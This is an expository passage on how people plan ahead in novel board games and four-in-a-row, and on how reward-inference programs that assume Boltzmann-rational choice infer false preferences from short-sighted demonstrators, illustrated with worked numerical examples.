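Unlike the maze experiments, board games involve an opponent, so a player who looks ahead also has to predict someone else's choices. They are also easy to vary, since a small change to familiar rules can call for a different plan. Collins, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games*, used such changes to study how people play a game for the first time. *Nature* published the study in 2026.

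The researchers designed 121 games in which two players take turns placing pieces on a grid. The simplest games use boards from 3 by 3 to 10 by 10 squares, and the first player to get a certain number of pieces in a row wins. Other games count only diagonal lines, let one player place two pieces on the first turn, or require a longer line from one player than from the other. In ten "misère" games, the first player to complete a line loses. Over 1,000 people took part. Some judged the games without playing them, some played, and some watched other people's matches and predicted the next move.

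### A player who looks one move ahead

In the researchers' model of a beginner, which they call the Intuitive Gamer, a player imagines placing a piece on each empty square and gives the square a score:

score = 2^n₁ + 2^n₂ + 2^(1 − d)

The first term rewards progress. Here n₁ is the length of the longest unbroken line of her own that the piece would create, counting only lines with room to grow into a winning one, plus 1 if the move wins the game. The second term rewards blocking, using the length of the line the opponent would create on the same square. Unless the opponent would win there, the model subtracts one half from that length, because people tend to put attack before defence. The third term favours the centre, which lies on more possible lines than the edges do, and d is the distance from the centre, scaled from 0 to 1.

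Suppose four in a row wins. The first two terms then give these points:

| What the move does | Points |
|---|---|
| Completes her own line of four | 2^5 = 32 |
| Stops the opponent from completing four | 2^4 = 16 |
| Makes her own line of three | 2^3 = 8 |
| Stops the opponent from making three | 2^2.5 ≈ 5.7 |
| Makes her own line of two | 2^2 = 4 |
| Stops the opponent from making two | 2^1.5 ≈ 2.8 |

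The player then chooses a move using the Boltzmann model's exponential formula, with these scores in place of the true long-run values. If one square lets her make three in a row and another lets her block the opponent's three, and the squares are otherwise alike, she makes her own three about nine times in ten, and she almost never passes up a win.

Some of her mistakes are systematic because the score covers only the immediate result of a move. A move that creates two separate lines of three gets the same 8 points as a move that creates one, since only the longest line counts. But two lines usually win the game, because the opponent can block only one of them. To see the difference, she would have to look two moves further ahead, to the opponent's reply and then her own next turn.

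The one-step rule takes very little computation. In simulated games, the Intuitive Gamer evaluated an average of 57 positions per move, compared with about 31,000 for the Expert Gamer, a model that searches about five moves ahead and scores the whole board each time. Collins and colleagues compared both with a Random Gamer, which picks any empty square with equal probability.

### Judging a game from a few imagined matches

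A person who wants to know whether a new game is fair can imagine how a match would go. In the model, she plays both sides in her head, choosing every move by the one-step rule, until one side wins or the board is full. She does this about six times and works out the expected payoff:

expected payoff = (wins for the first player − wins for the second player) / number of imagined matches

With four wins, one loss and one draw for the first player, the payoff is (4 − 1)/6 = 0.5, so the game favours whoever starts. The player looks only one move ahead at each turn, but follows each imagined match to its end.

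In a test of this, 238 people each judged ten new games. They read the rules, thought for at least a minute, and estimated the chance of a draw and the chance that the first player would win if there was no draw. They could also try out moves on an empty on-screen board. *People use fast, goal-directed simulation to reason about novel games* (Zhang, Collins and colleagues, 2024), which presented the first version of the model, reports that many participants used this board to play against an imaginary opponent, often badly. This suggests that people do imagine matches, although the board may have encouraged them to.

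The table shows how much of the variation in people's average judgments each model explains across the 121 games.

| Model | How it chooses moves | R-squared |
|---|---|---|
| Intuitive Gamer | One move ahead, with some randomness | 0.81 |
| Expert Gamer | About five moves ahead | 0.65 |
| Monte Carlo tree search | Near-perfect play, after thousands of simulated continuations | 0.60 |
| Intuitive Gamer without randomness | Always the top-scoring square | 0.53 |
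| Random Gamer | Any empty square | 0.47 |

When the researchers split the participants in two, one half's averages predicted the other's with an R-squared of 0.82, so the Intuitive Gamer did about as well as any model could. Even random play explains almost half of the variation, because some results hardly depend on skill. For example, if a player needs ten in a row on a 10-by-10 board, the match will almost certainly end in a draw. Removing the randomness from the Intuitive Gamer makes its predictions much worse, presumably because the simulated matches then all go much the same way.

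The deeper models did worse partly because they play too well. For 78 of the games, the researchers knew or could estimate the result under perfect play. The Expert Gamer predicted the correct result for 92 per cent of them, the Intuitive Gamer for 75 per cent and people for 69 per cent. But the researchers told participants to assume that both players would play "reasonably". Someone capable of a deep search might still have imagined two ordinary players, so these judgments are only indirect evidence of how far people look ahead when choosing their own moves.

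The figure of six imagined matches is also indirect, because Collins and colleagues chose it to reproduce how much people disagreed about a game. In an even game without draws, estimates from one match each will be either 1 or −1, estimates from six will typically miss the true value of 0 by about 0.4, and estimates from a hundred by about 0.1. But people can also disagree because they have different ideas of reasonable play or use the answer scale differently, and any such disagreement makes the estimated number of matches too low. When the researchers let the model stop matches early, the best number was closer to four. The 2024 version used 20 matches, many of them unfinished. It isn't an independent check, because its 484 participants appear to be the 238 people here plus another 246 who rated how much fun the games would be.

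### First matches between beginners

People's moves in a game are better evidence than their judgments about it. Collins and colleagues paired 302 people online to play each other. Each participant played five new games and tic-tac-toe, once each, with no time limit and a bonus of 50 cents per win. The researchers used 40 of the new games and recorded 1,808 matches and 9,892 moves. They seem to have counted each match twice, once for each player, since 302 people playing six matches in pairs would produce only about 900.

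The Intuitive Gamer predicted the moves best. Its average log-likelihood per move was 0.51 higher than the Expert Gamer's and 0.68 higher than the Random Gamer's, so it typically gave the actual move about 1.7 times as much probability as the Expert Gamer did and twice as much as random choice. With 25 empty squares, random choice gives each square 4 per cent, so the Intuitive Gamer would still give a typical move only about 8 per cent, and much of what beginners do remains unpredictable.

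The researchers also treated each person's moves as a mixture of the three models. The Intuitive Gamer accounted for more than half of the mixture for 243 of the 302 participants. Of the rest, some played more like the Random Gamer and some more like the Expert Gamer.

In another experiment, 314 new participants watched videos of these matches. Each video stopped at three points, and participants distributed five clicks over the squares where they thought the player should go next. Their predictions were closest to the Intuitive Gamer's, and closer to the Random Gamer's than to the Expert Gamer's. One reason is that the Expert Gamer often favours a few strong moves that beginners don't find obvious. Another is that when its deep search shows that the position is lost against perfect play, it rates every move as equally bad and spreads its choices over many squares, while a beginner who hasn't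 seen that far still tries to block.

These comparisons test more than depth, because the Expert Gamer also scores positions differently. It adds up the lines around every piece on the board, while the Intuitive Gamer considers only the lines through one square. Collins and colleagues fixed the Expert Gamer's depth in advance instead of fitting it to the participants, and they had not yet tested how well it describes real experts. Their fairness study supports the claim about depth more directly, since adding deeper search to the Intuitive Gamer made it worse at predicting people's judgments. The play study is evidence against one particular deep planner, but it doesn't rule out that people sometimes look two or three moves ahead.

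Players also offered 142 draws, and their opponents refused 59 of them. A draw paid nothing, so the only benefit of accepting was to save time. In an exploratory analysis, players were more willing to refuse a draw in games that other people had rated as fun. An observer who counted only the 50-cent bonus would have to conclude that these players overestimated their chances of winning.

### Misère games and late positions

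The Intuitive Gamer was the best of the three models in 37 of the 41 games. One exception was tic-tac-toe, which participants already knew. Others were unusual games, especially misère games, where completing a line loses. The usual strategy of building lines and blocking the opponent's fails there, and players have to avoid running out of safe squares instead. In the prediction experiment, people sometimes spread their clicks more evenly across the board in misère positions than either the Intuitive or the Expert Gamer did, as if they had little idea which moves were good.

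Late in a match, models that search deeper described people about as well as the one-step model. Collins and colleagues found this only after looking at the data, and they suggest that people may be more motivated near the end or may find it easier to think ahead with fewer moves to consider. The second explanation is plausible because the next three moves can be played in 13,800 ways when 25 squares are empty, but in only 120 ways when six are. In the gem puzzles, people also seemed to look further ahead when a problem required it. If they do the same in board games, the one-step rule describes how beginners play when many squares are empty, rather than a limit on what they can do.

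The participants may also have brought the one-step rules from tic-tac-toe instead of working them out from the instructions, which would explain why misère games confused them. Collins and colleagues acknowledge that the games, though new, belonged to a familiar genre. They leave open whether people would also look just one move ahead in chess or Go, or in a game unlike any they had played.

### What practice adds in four-in-a-row

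Van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues (2023), in *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay*, studied what happens when people keep playing the same game. They used four-in-a-row, in which players can place a piece on any empty square of a 4-by-9 board. Their model of a player, which the Expert Gamer adapts, works as follows:

1. Before each move, the player overlooks some patterns on the board at random. She continues to miss them in every position she imagines until she has moved.
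2. She scores the position after each possible move with a weighted sum of patterns, such as two or three in a row, minus the opponent's patterns. Some random error enters each score.
3. She drops moves that score much worse than the best one.
4. She takes the most promising move and considers the opponent's replies, assuming that the opponent will choose the one that is worst for her.
5. She revises the value of her move and continues with whichever line now looks best. After each round, she has a fixed chance of stopping and playing the move with the highest value.

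Suppose a player scores two moves at 2.3 and 1.8. She examines the first and finds that her opponent's reply could lower its score to 0.3, so she turns to the second. This is the best-first search from the click-to-reveal task, with an opponent added.

To test the model, the researchers had 40 people play each other for about 50 minutes, with no time limit on moves. They fitted the model to some of each person's moves, and it correctly predicted 41 per cent of the rest, each of which was a choice among up to 36 open squares. Versions without the search, or without the chance of overlooking patterns, predicted moves less accurately. In a separate experiment with ten people, the squares included in the model's search also tended to be those the players looked at.

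In this model, oversights are just as common when they would do more harm, whereas Boltzmann errors become rarer. A player is as likely to overlook three in a row, which could decide the game on the next move, as a harmless pair. An observer who assumes Boltzmann choice will find it hard to explain why someone who wants to win would fail to block an obvious threat.

In the learning experiment, 30 people played computer opponents in five sessions, no more than two days apart. Their playing strength rose by 90 points on the Elo scale used in chess. A player rated 90 points above her opponent can expect to score about 63 per cent, counting a draw as half a win. The researchers estimated how much each change in the fitted model contributed to the gain.

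| Change between sessions 1 and 5 | Elo points | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Deeper planning | +36 | 11 |
| Fewer overlooked patterns | +46 | 12 |
| Change in heuristic quality | −7 | 4 |
| Total gain in strength | +90 | 26 |

Heuristic quality is how closely the weighted sum of patterns agrees with the result of a position under perfect play. The three changes add up to about 75 points, which leaves about 15 unexplained. Planning depth rose by about a quarter of a move per session, or roughly one move in total. People played faster in later sessions, so longer thinking time does not explain the increase. The breakdown of points depends on the model. Nobody changed one ability while holding the others fixed, so the 36 points are a statistical estimate of what deeper planning added.

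Heuristic quality did not improve, perhaps because the participants already knew roughly which patterns matter. This fits the view that beginners bring usable rules from related games, while practice teaches them to overlook less and search further. The researchers also propose that recognising patterns quickly lets players evaluate more positions in the same time, and so search deeper. In a memory test, people who had taken part in the learning experiment were better than newcomers at reconstructing the patterns that the model uses to score a board.

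Data from the mobile app Peak largely confirmed these results outside the laboratory. Van Opheusden and colleagues randomly selected 1,000 users who had played at least 100 games and compared their play across five blocks of 20 games. Their playing strength and planning depth rose, and they overlooked fewer patterns. The fitted trends imply a gain of about 90 Elo points and a little under one move of depth between the first block and the last, similar to the laboratory results. But the app users' heuristic quality also improved. They had started with a worse sense than the laboratory participants of which patterns matter, so they had more to learn.

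### More time without better play

If the fitted depth measures how much a player calculates, it should increase when she has longer to think. Van Opheusden and colleagues tested this with another 30 people, who had 5, 10 or 20 seconds per move, depending on the game. Depth rose with the time limit, by roughly 0.6 of a move from 5 seconds to 20. It was also lower overall than in the learning experiment, which had no time limit.

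But people did not detectably play better when they had more time. In the fitted model, they also overlooked more patterns, which cancelled out the benefit of the extra search. The reason is unclear. Perhaps their attention wandered at a slower pace, or perhaps the model counted some other kind of mistake as inattention.

The result makes it harder to judge how well people plan from how well they play. Two people with the same rating may search to different depths if the one who looks further ahead also overlooks more. An observer who saw only game results would credit them with the same ability, although a reminder to check for threats would probably help the deeper searcher more.

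### One move or five

The two studies seem to disagree. Collins and colleagues found that beginners look one move ahead, while players in the 2023 study had fitted planning depths of 4 to 6 moves, and about 5 even in their first session. Practice probably explains only part of the gap. Collins and colleagues' participants played each game once, whereas the first four-in-a-row session in the 2023 study lasted half an hour and included several games. But four more sessions added only about one move of depth, so the first half hour is unlikely to have added four.

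The studies also count depth differently. Van Opheusden and colleagues count both players' moves along the single best line the model has found. A depth of five therefore means three of the player's own moves and two replies, and she may have followed other lines for only a move or two. Looking five moves ahead along every line from an empty board would mean considering about 45 million sequences. The Intuitive Gamer's depth is slightly more than one move, because its blocking score depends on what the opponent could do next.

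Van Opheusden and colleagues warn against taking the estimated depths of 4 to 6 literally. Their players reported looking less far ahead, and earlier studies had found lower numbers. Random errors add up along each line of play, so the model plans later moves more loosely than the first few. It also stops searching at random, so it often continues after its choice has stopped changing. People are better at knowing when to stop. When the researchers added a rule that ends the search once the decision is unlikely to change, the estimated depth fell. Moves alone don't reveal exactly when a person stops searching, but planning depth increased with expertise under a range of stopping rules.

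Language models that write out their reasoning can seem to search ahead without using what they find. In *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) found that such models often wrote down several moves of four-in-a-row in advance, but that a rule scoring only the position after the first move predicted their choices best. This resembles the one-step play of human novices more than the deeper search of experts. The comparison is loose, because the researchers read the models' search from text, while earlier work inferred people's search from their moves.

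The 2023 model, unlike the Expert Gamer, also allows for inattention. A player who searches several moves ahead but overlooks a line at the start may make a move that looks as if she never searched. The one-step model could then predict her moves better than a deep planner that sees every line. To settle this, researchers would have to fit both kinds of model to the same people, from their first game to their hundredth. The 4-by-9 version of four-in-a-row is already among the 121 games, so the two groups could start there. Until then, the increase in search depth with practice is better established than the number of moves people search ahead at first or after practice.

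## The short-sighted demonstrator: how a Boltzmann model infers the wrong reward

In reward inference, the demonstrator is the person a program observes, and the program's model of her is misspecified when she plans differently from the way it assumes. A small calculation shows how a program that assumes Boltzmann choice can infer a false preference when the demonstrator has a short planning horizon.

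### Two exits

A woman can leave a building by exit A, 2 steps away, or exit B, 6 steps away. Leaving by A is worth 1 point to her and leaving by B is worth 4, perhaps because she parked outside B. Each step to an exit multiplies its value by 0.95. She looks only 3 steps ahead, so she never considers B and goes to A.

The program that watches her has two hypotheses, which it treats as equally likely at first. Under H1, the true one, A is worth 1 and B is worth 4. Under H2, A is worth 4 and B is worth 1. It assumes that she is Boltzmann-rational with β = 1, so it works out the full value of both exits and then the probability that she goes to A:

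- H1: A is worth 1 × 0.95² = 0.90 and B is worth 4 × 0.95⁶ = 2.94, so P(A) = 0.115
- H2: A is worth 4 × 0.95² = 3.61 and B is worth 1 × 0.95⁶ = 0.74, so P(A) = 0.947

By Bayes' rule, the probability of H2 rises from 0.5 to 0.947 / (0.947 + 0.115) = 0.89. If the program then drives her to A, the exit she seems to want, she gets 1 point instead of 4.

An observer who knows that she plans only three steps ahead counts B as 0 under both hypotheses. With the same β, this observer expects her to go to A with probability 0.71 under H1 and 0.97 under H2, so the probability of H2 rises only to 0.58. The table shows how the probability of the false hypothesis grows if she repeats the walk several times without learning about B.

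| Observer | After 1 choice | After 3 choices | After 10 choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boltzmann, β = 1 | 0.89 | 0.998 | Practically 1 |
| Boltzmann, β = 0.1 | 0.56 | 0.67 | 0.92 |
| Three-step horizon, β = 1 | 0.58 | 0.72 | 0.96 |
| Three-step horizon, no random errors | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

More data makes the Boltzmann observer more confident of the wrong answer. Each walk to A is 8.2 times as probable under H2 as under H1, so three walks bring the odds on H2 to about 550 to 1. Random mistakes go in both directions and average out over more observations, but this woman makes the same mistake every time, and the observer counts each repetition as new evidence for H2.

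Even an observer that knows her horizon can infer the wrong reward if it assumes β = 1. It then expects her to miss exit A about 29 per cent of the time if A is worth only 1 point, so it takes ten walks to A in a row as evidence that she likes A strongly. The probability of each hypothesis stays at 0.5 only if the observer also knows that she makes no random errors within her horizon. This is correct because she would have gone to A under either hypothesis. Her behaviour contains no information about B, so a correct model can only keep the observer from drawing a false conclusion.

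The Boltzmann observer is also slow to correct a false conclusion. Suppose someone tells her about exit B after three walks, and she uses it from then on. Her first walk to B lowers the observer's probability for H2 only from 0.998 to 0.97, and the probability doesn't fall below one half until her third. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* notes that several earlier methods allow for a person's uncertainty or mistakes but still assume that her policy never changes.

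*Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) describes the same kind of error in a shopper who buys a product in flashy packaging because she had no way to judge the cheaper one on its merits. A robot that assumes she compared the two will infer that she values flashy packaging. In the worst case, her choice is the worst, under her true reward function, of the options the robot assumes she compared, and the robot's beliefs move strongly towards the opposite of that reward function. This happens with the two exits, because A is the worse of the two.

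### Simulated people with known biases

In their 2021 study, Chan and colleagues measured how much damage such errors do. They simulated all their demonstrators because nobody can assign a real person a bias or know that person's true reward function, which is needed to check the program's answer.

They created each bias by changing one part of Bellman's recursion. Besides the short horizon and steep discounting, they included hyperbolic discounting and these five:

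- Noise: a Boltzmann average replaces the choice of the best action.
- Illusion of control: the planner raises every transition probability to some power and rescales the results. With a power of 2, a move that works 80 per cent of the time seems to work 94 per cent of the time.
- Optimism or pessimism: good outcomes seem more likely than they are, or less likely.
- Distorted gains and losses: the planner takes the logarithm of each reward's size and can give losses extra weight.
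- Extremal bias: the planner cares about the best moment of a path more than about the total.

The first tests used 20 small random worlds. In each world, three states carried rewards, each with four possible values, which makes 64 possible reward functions. The program received paths of 3, 15 or 30 actions and applied Bayes' rule exactly. Chan and colleagues scored it by log loss, the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the true reward function, so lower is better. If all 64 functions start out equally likely, a program that learns nothing from the paths scores ln 64, or about 4.16.

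When the program assumed Boltzmann choice with β = 10, its log loss rose by far more than it differed between any two correctly modelled biases. The program could even do worse than if it had ignored the behaviour and kept its prior. The example of the two exits shows how. With two equally likely hypotheses, keeping the prior gives a log loss of ln 2, or 0.69. The woman goes to A under both hypotheses, so after one choice the Boltzmann observer has a log loss of 0.12 if H2 is true and 2.22 if H1 is true. The average is 1.17, rising to 3.16 after three choices.

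The second setting, a 5-by-5 grid, contains a case much like the two exits. The demonstrator walks on slippery ice, so she moves in the intended direction 80 per cent of the time, and she loses 10 points if she falls into a hole. Two squares hold rewards of up to 4 points each. If she looks at most four steps ahead, she may see only the nearer reward and walk to it. A program that assumes Boltzmann choice infers that the farther reward can't be worth much more than the nearer one.

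Approximate models of a bias did much better. In many cases, a program that assumed the right kind of bias with the wrong strength had a clearly lower log loss than one that assumed Boltzmann choice. Confusing a short horizon with steep discounting was also less harmful than ignoring short-sightedness altogether. In the building, an observer who believes the woman looks four or five steps ahead makes the same inference as one who knows she looks three, because B is beyond her horizon in each case. An observer who mistakes her short horizon for discounting with a factor of 0.5 gives H2 a probability of 0.57 after one choice, compared with 0.89 for the Boltzmann observer. But an observer who believes she looks six steps ahead assumes she takes B into account, and so makes the original mistake.

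### When a short horizon reveals more

Chan and colleagues also found that a program can learn more from biased behaviour than from optimal behaviour, provided it has the right model of the bias. In the random worlds, given enough data, this happened for at least one strength of every bias except the distorted gains and losses.

The grid with the two rewards shows why. Suppose the far reward is worth 4 points and the near one is worth either 0 or 1. An optimal demonstrator walks round the hole to the far reward in both cases, so nobody can tell from her path what the near one is worth to her. A demonstrator who looks only five steps ahead mistakenly goes to the near reward if it is worth 1 and leaves it alone if it is worth 0, so her path reveals its value.

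The third setting was a simulated lane merge. The demonstrator wants to move her car into the right lane, between two slower cars, without losing speed. There are four possible values for how much she cares about speed, and the program has to work out which is hers. If it learns nothing, its log loss is ln 4 = 1.386.

With a planning horizon of 7 steps, she merged between the other cars however much she cared about speed, and the log loss was 1.383. With horizons of 3 and 5 steps, she overtook the car in front by driving off the road if she cared enough about speed, and merged otherwise. The log loss fell to 0.690 at horizon 3 and 0.824 at horizon 5. These losses are almost exactly what we would expect from watching which manoeuvre she chose. If two of the four values for how much she cares about speed lead to each manoeuvre, the program can rule out half of them, and its log loss is ln 2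 = 0.693. If three lead to one manoeuvre and one leads to the other, the average log loss is ¾ × ln 3 = 0.824.

In this test, the researchers gave the program the exact planning horizon. They also had to invent a formula for how a driver's path might vary around her plan, because the simulated drivers made no random errors. The scenario shows that a short horizon can reveal differences in preferences that don't show in good driving, but one merge with four reward functions can't show how often this happens.

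Noise can be informative for the same reason. In an example based on one of their proofs, a person chooses between a button that pays 1, 2 or 3 points and a button that pays nothing. An optimal person always presses the paying button, so her choices don't show how much it pays. A Boltzmann chooser with β = 1 presses it 73, 88 or 95 per cent of the time, depending on the payment, so the frequency reveals the payment over many choices. But if her β were 2, a rate of 88 per cent would mean a payment of 1 point instead of 2, so the benefit depends on knowing how she errs.

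Chan and colleagues suggest that people could learn to act short-sightedly when they demonstrate a task to a robot. This might reveal how they value nearby outcomes but would hide how they value distant ones, as exit B shows. They would also each have to keep to a horizon that the robot knows, and nobody had tested whether people can do this.

### How accurate the model has to be

No model of a person will be exactly right, so it matters how quickly small errors in the model lead to large errors in the inferred reward function. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) proves one discouraging result and one encouraging one. The discouraging result concerns tasks with a continuous range of actions, such as steering. For any set of observed actions, there is a possible demonstrator whose behaviour differs arbitrarily little from the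 program's model but who leads the program to a badly wrong reward function. The proof constructs this demonstrator by changing the model's probabilities at exactly the observed actions, and real people are unlikely to differ from the model in that way.

The encouraging result limits the average error:

average squared error in the rewards ≤ (2 / c) × average difference between the person's choices and the model's

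The difference on the right is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are. If it halves, so does the limit on the error. The number c measures how sharply the evidence distinguishes one set of rewards from another. It must be above zero, which roughly means that raising the reward for an option never makes a person who already prefers it turn away from it. Skalse and Abate warn that a small mistake about the discount factor can do great damage in the worst case, whereas this result concerns the average when the condition on c holds.

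Hong and colleagues checked their conclusion with simulated biases in grids and in Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft, and with demonstrations by real people. Small errors in the model of the demonstrator did not lead to large errors in the inferred rewards.

But a strict planning horizon doesn't meet the condition. The short-sighted demonstrators in this analysis have a smaller discount factor, so distant rewards still influence their choices a little. The woman in the building has a strict horizon and goes to A whether B is worth 4 points or 400. Because B's value doesn't affect her choices, c is zero in that direction and the formula sets no limit on the error. The model's error isn't small in her case either, because the model gives her actual choice a probability of only 0.115 under her true reward function.

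### Fitting the rationality coefficient

Supporters of the Boltzmann model can reply that β = 1 was too high for this woman, and that a program could first measure how well she chooses and then interpret her mistakes accordingly. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues tested this idea in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022). In a calibration phase, the demonstrator pursues a reward function that has been given to the program, and the program finds the β that makes her behaviour most probable. It then uses this β to infer unknown reward functions.

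The simulated demonstrators moved through a 10-by-10 grid of squares in four colours, with a reward for each colour. After calibration on four reward functions, the program used five demonstrations to choose among 1,000 candidate reward functions. Ghosal and colleagues scored the result by regret, which is 0 if acting on the inferred reward function is as good as acting on the true one, and 1 if it is no better than acting at random.

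Fitting β helped with demonstrators who discounted steeply and with those who had the extremal bias. When demonstrators had both biases at medium strength, the regret was 0.37 with β = 1, 0.11 with the fitted β, and 0.05 for a program that knew the true biases. The margins of error are too wide to tell the last two figures apart, but in other conditions the program that knew the true biases did much better than the fitted β. Fitting β made no difference for optimistic and pessimistic demonstrators. It also failed for demonstrators with a discount factor of 0.1, who give a reward two steps later only a hundredth of the weight of an immediate one. The fitted model described their behaviour well, but equally well with every candidate reward function.

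Most of the benefit comes from avoiding a β that is too high. If a person picks an option worth d points less than the best one, the Boltzmann model gives her choice a probability of at most exp(−β × d) under her true reward function. For the woman at exit A, d is about 2, so that probability is at most 0.13 at a β of 1 and 0.00004 at a β of 5. A program using the higher value therefore nearly rules out her true reward function after one mistake. If the demonstrator is optimal, a low β does little harm, because her true reward function still fits her choices as well as any other. Ghosal and colleagues therefore recommend guessing low when β is uncertain.

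A low β still can't correct an error that always goes in the same direction. For any β above zero, the Boltzmann model gives the walk to A a probability above one half under H2 and below one half under H1. Each walk to A is therefore evidence for H2, and a lower β only weakens that evidence. At a β of 0.1, the probability of H2 reaches 0.99 after 20 walks instead of three. A wrong β only rescales the inferred rewards, as *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes, and leaves their order unchanged.

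Calibrating β on this woman's choices also causes problems. If the program tells her that A is worth 1 and B is worth 4, she goes to A every time, and the best-fitting β is 0, as if she chose by tossing a coin. If the program swaps the values, she still goes to A every time, and the best-fitting β is infinite, as if she never made a mistake. Fitting both cases together gives a β of about 0.14. The probability of H2 is then 0.58 after one walk and 0.73 after three, almost the same as for the observer who knows her horizon and assumes a β of 1. So fitting β can prevent a great deal of overconfidence. But the fitted model predicts that she will go to A only 43 per cent of the time under her true reward function, which gives ten walks to A in a row a 1 in 4,500 chance. An observer who knows her horizon and also fits β would find that she makes no random errors, and would stop drawing conclusions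 about B.

### A different β for every choice

*Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* proposes a more flexible version for training language models on human comparisons. A second language model estimates how likely it is that a bias influenced a given answer, and the program lowers β for the suspicious ones:

β = 1 / (1 + exp(−k × (threshold − estimated probability of bias)))

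With a threshold of 0.5 and a k of 10, an answer with a 90 per cent chance of bias gets a β of 0.02, and one with a 10 per cent chance gets 0.98. The method reduced bias in the trained models even when most of the training answers were biased. The researchers simulated the human answers by marking the biased option as preferred, usually three times out of four.

In the building, such a program could set β near zero for the walk to A and learn nothing from it, which is better than learning something false. But it would have to recognise the walk as a mistake. The questions in the 2026 study have correct answers, so a judge can spot a biased reply without knowing the person. Whether walking to A is a mistake depends on what A and B are worth to her, which is what the program is meant to infer. If it discounts every walk to the nearer exit, it will also learn nothing from people who do prefer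 that exit.

Asking people to compare routes may work better than adjusting β. Someone comparing two finished routes doesn't have to find either of them, so a map with both exits marked would bring B to the woman's attention. But comparisons don't remove every kind of short-sightedness. Ghosal and colleagues simulated people who gave less weight to the later parts of a route. Even a program with the true model could recover the rewards for a narrower range of discount factors from comparisons than from demonstrations.

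### Tests with real people

Ghosal and colleagues also ran a study in which seven people each gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five reward functions. Because the researchers had told participants the reward functions, the researchers could check the program's answers. Fitting β detectably improved inference from demonstrations (p = 0.02) but not from comparisons (p = 0.34), which people answered almost perfectly.

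The demonstrations were difficult mainly because of the controls. The grid ran at six steps per second, and the marker kept sliding in its last direction if the player pressed nothing. Slips of the finger are much closer to random noise than planning errors are, so this was a favourable test for β. Participants could also study the grid for as long as they liked before starting.

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger test, using recordings of 52 people crossing a simulated road on foot and 47 people overtaking cars on a simulated highway. The method learns one reward function and several policies, each of which adds up rewards over a different number of steps, from 2 to 10 for pedestrians and from 12 to 24 for drivers. It then mixes these policies according to the situation. The table shows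 how often each method's most probable action matched the person's action in episodes held out from training.

| Method | Pedestrians | Drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Standard inference with a full horizon | 54.9% | 62.9% |
| One fixed depth | 61.0% | 65.4% |
| Depth can change between episodes | 61.7% | 67.5% |
| Depth can change with the situation | 64.7% | 71.8% |
| Copying people's actions without inferring a reward | 68.9% | 79.4% |

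Allowing for limited foresight clearly improved the predictions. The version whose depth changes only between episodes has as many parameters as the full method, so flexibility alone doesn't explain the full method's advantage. But a method can predict actions well without finding the right reward function, and direct copying predicted them best.

The inferred rewards differed much less between the two methods than the two exits might suggest. Across participants, the rewards from the new method and from standard inference had an average correlation of about 0.75 for pedestrians and 0.86 for drivers. Repeated runs of a single method agreed only about as well, with correlations of 0.80 to 0.85 for pedestrians and 0.83 to 0.88 for drivers. For example, pedestrians stood still more often than they stepped forward in six of the ten kinds of traffic situation that Kim and colleagues compared.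 Both methods still inferred a higher reward for stepping forward in all ten, so even standard inference did not infer a preference for waiting from how often people waited.

This is evidence that assuming full foresight doesn't always distort the rewards badly. The distortion may be small in road tasks because the most important consequences, such as a collision, follow within seconds. The policies in the new method also include a learned estimate of what comes after the last step they add up, so none of them is as short-sighted as the woman in the building. Nobody knows what the participants really wanted, so the two methods could agree on a reward function and both be wrong.

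### Four false preferences

The table applies the Boltzmann model to four of the planning limits from the earlier experiments. Each entry gives the smallest change in one reward that would explain the behaviour if the person kept repeating it, with the other rewards held at their true values. The entries are inferences from the model, not results computed from data.

| Planning limit | What the person does | What a Boltzmann observer would infer |
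|---|---|---|
| Pruning | Avoids a loss of 70 points that opens the way to a gain of 140 | The loss feels like 140 points or more |
| Short horizon | Goes to exit A, worth 1, and never considers exit B, worth 4 | B is worth less than about 1.2 |
| Ignored obstacle | Drives over ice between parked cars when a safe route is available | Crossing the ice is worth at least 80 points |
| One-step play | Chooses evenly between making one line of three and making two at once, which would win | Winning is worth nothing beyond the lines themselves |

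The results of Faulkner and colleagues give some support to the pruning entry, since a model without pruning made their participants seem more averse to the large loss. In Banerjee and colleagues' simulation of the ignored obstacle, the fit was poor even with a reward for driving on ice.

Such a poor fit could at least show that a program's model of the person is wrong. Ghosal and colleagues also found that no candidate reward function explained the behaviour of extremely optimistic or pessimistic demonstrators well. With a short-sighted demonstrator, the fit may be good even though the model is wrong. In the building, the false hypothesis predicts each walk to A with a probability of 0.947, so the woman's behaviour gives no sign that the model is wrong until she finds out about exit B.

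## The latent budget model: inferring planning limits and goals together

An observer who knows that the woman in the building looks only three steps ahead avoids most of the Boltzmann observer's mistake. Usually, though, nobody can tell a program how far ahead a person looks. Jacob, Gupta and Andreas (2023), in *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets*, propose that the program infer both how far ahead she looks and what she wants from her behaviour at the same time.

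In the latent budget model, each person has a thinking budget, which sets how long they search before acting. When the budget runs out, they take the action that looks best so far, with some random error. The budget can vary between decisions, but each person or group of similar people has a typical range. The budget is called "latent" because an observer sees only the resulting actions.

### Summing over budgets

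The observer doesn't know which budget lay behind a given action, so it considers all of them and weights each by its probability:

P(a | s, R) = Σ P(budget) · P(a | s, R, budget)

It then looks for the reward function R and the distribution of budgets that together make the observed actions most probable.

Suppose the observer of the two exits thinks the woman always searches the same number of steps ahead, either three or six with equal probability. If exit B is worth more to her, she goes to A with probability 0.71 when she searches three steps ahead and 0.12 when she searches six, which averages 0.41. If A is worth more to her, she goes to A with an average probability of 0.96. Seeing her walk to A once therefore raises the observer's probability for the false hypothesis, that she prefers A, to 0.96 / (0.96 + 0.41) = 0.70.

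Watching the same walk again adds little information, but a walk from another starting point can distinguish what she wants from how far ahead she looks. Suppose that, after three walks to A, she starts in a room two steps from both exits and leaves by B. The table gives the probability of the false hypothesis.

| Observer | After 1 walk to A | After 3 walks to A | After the walk to B |
|---|---|---|---|
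| Boltzmann, β = 1 | 0.89 | 0.998 | 0.97 |
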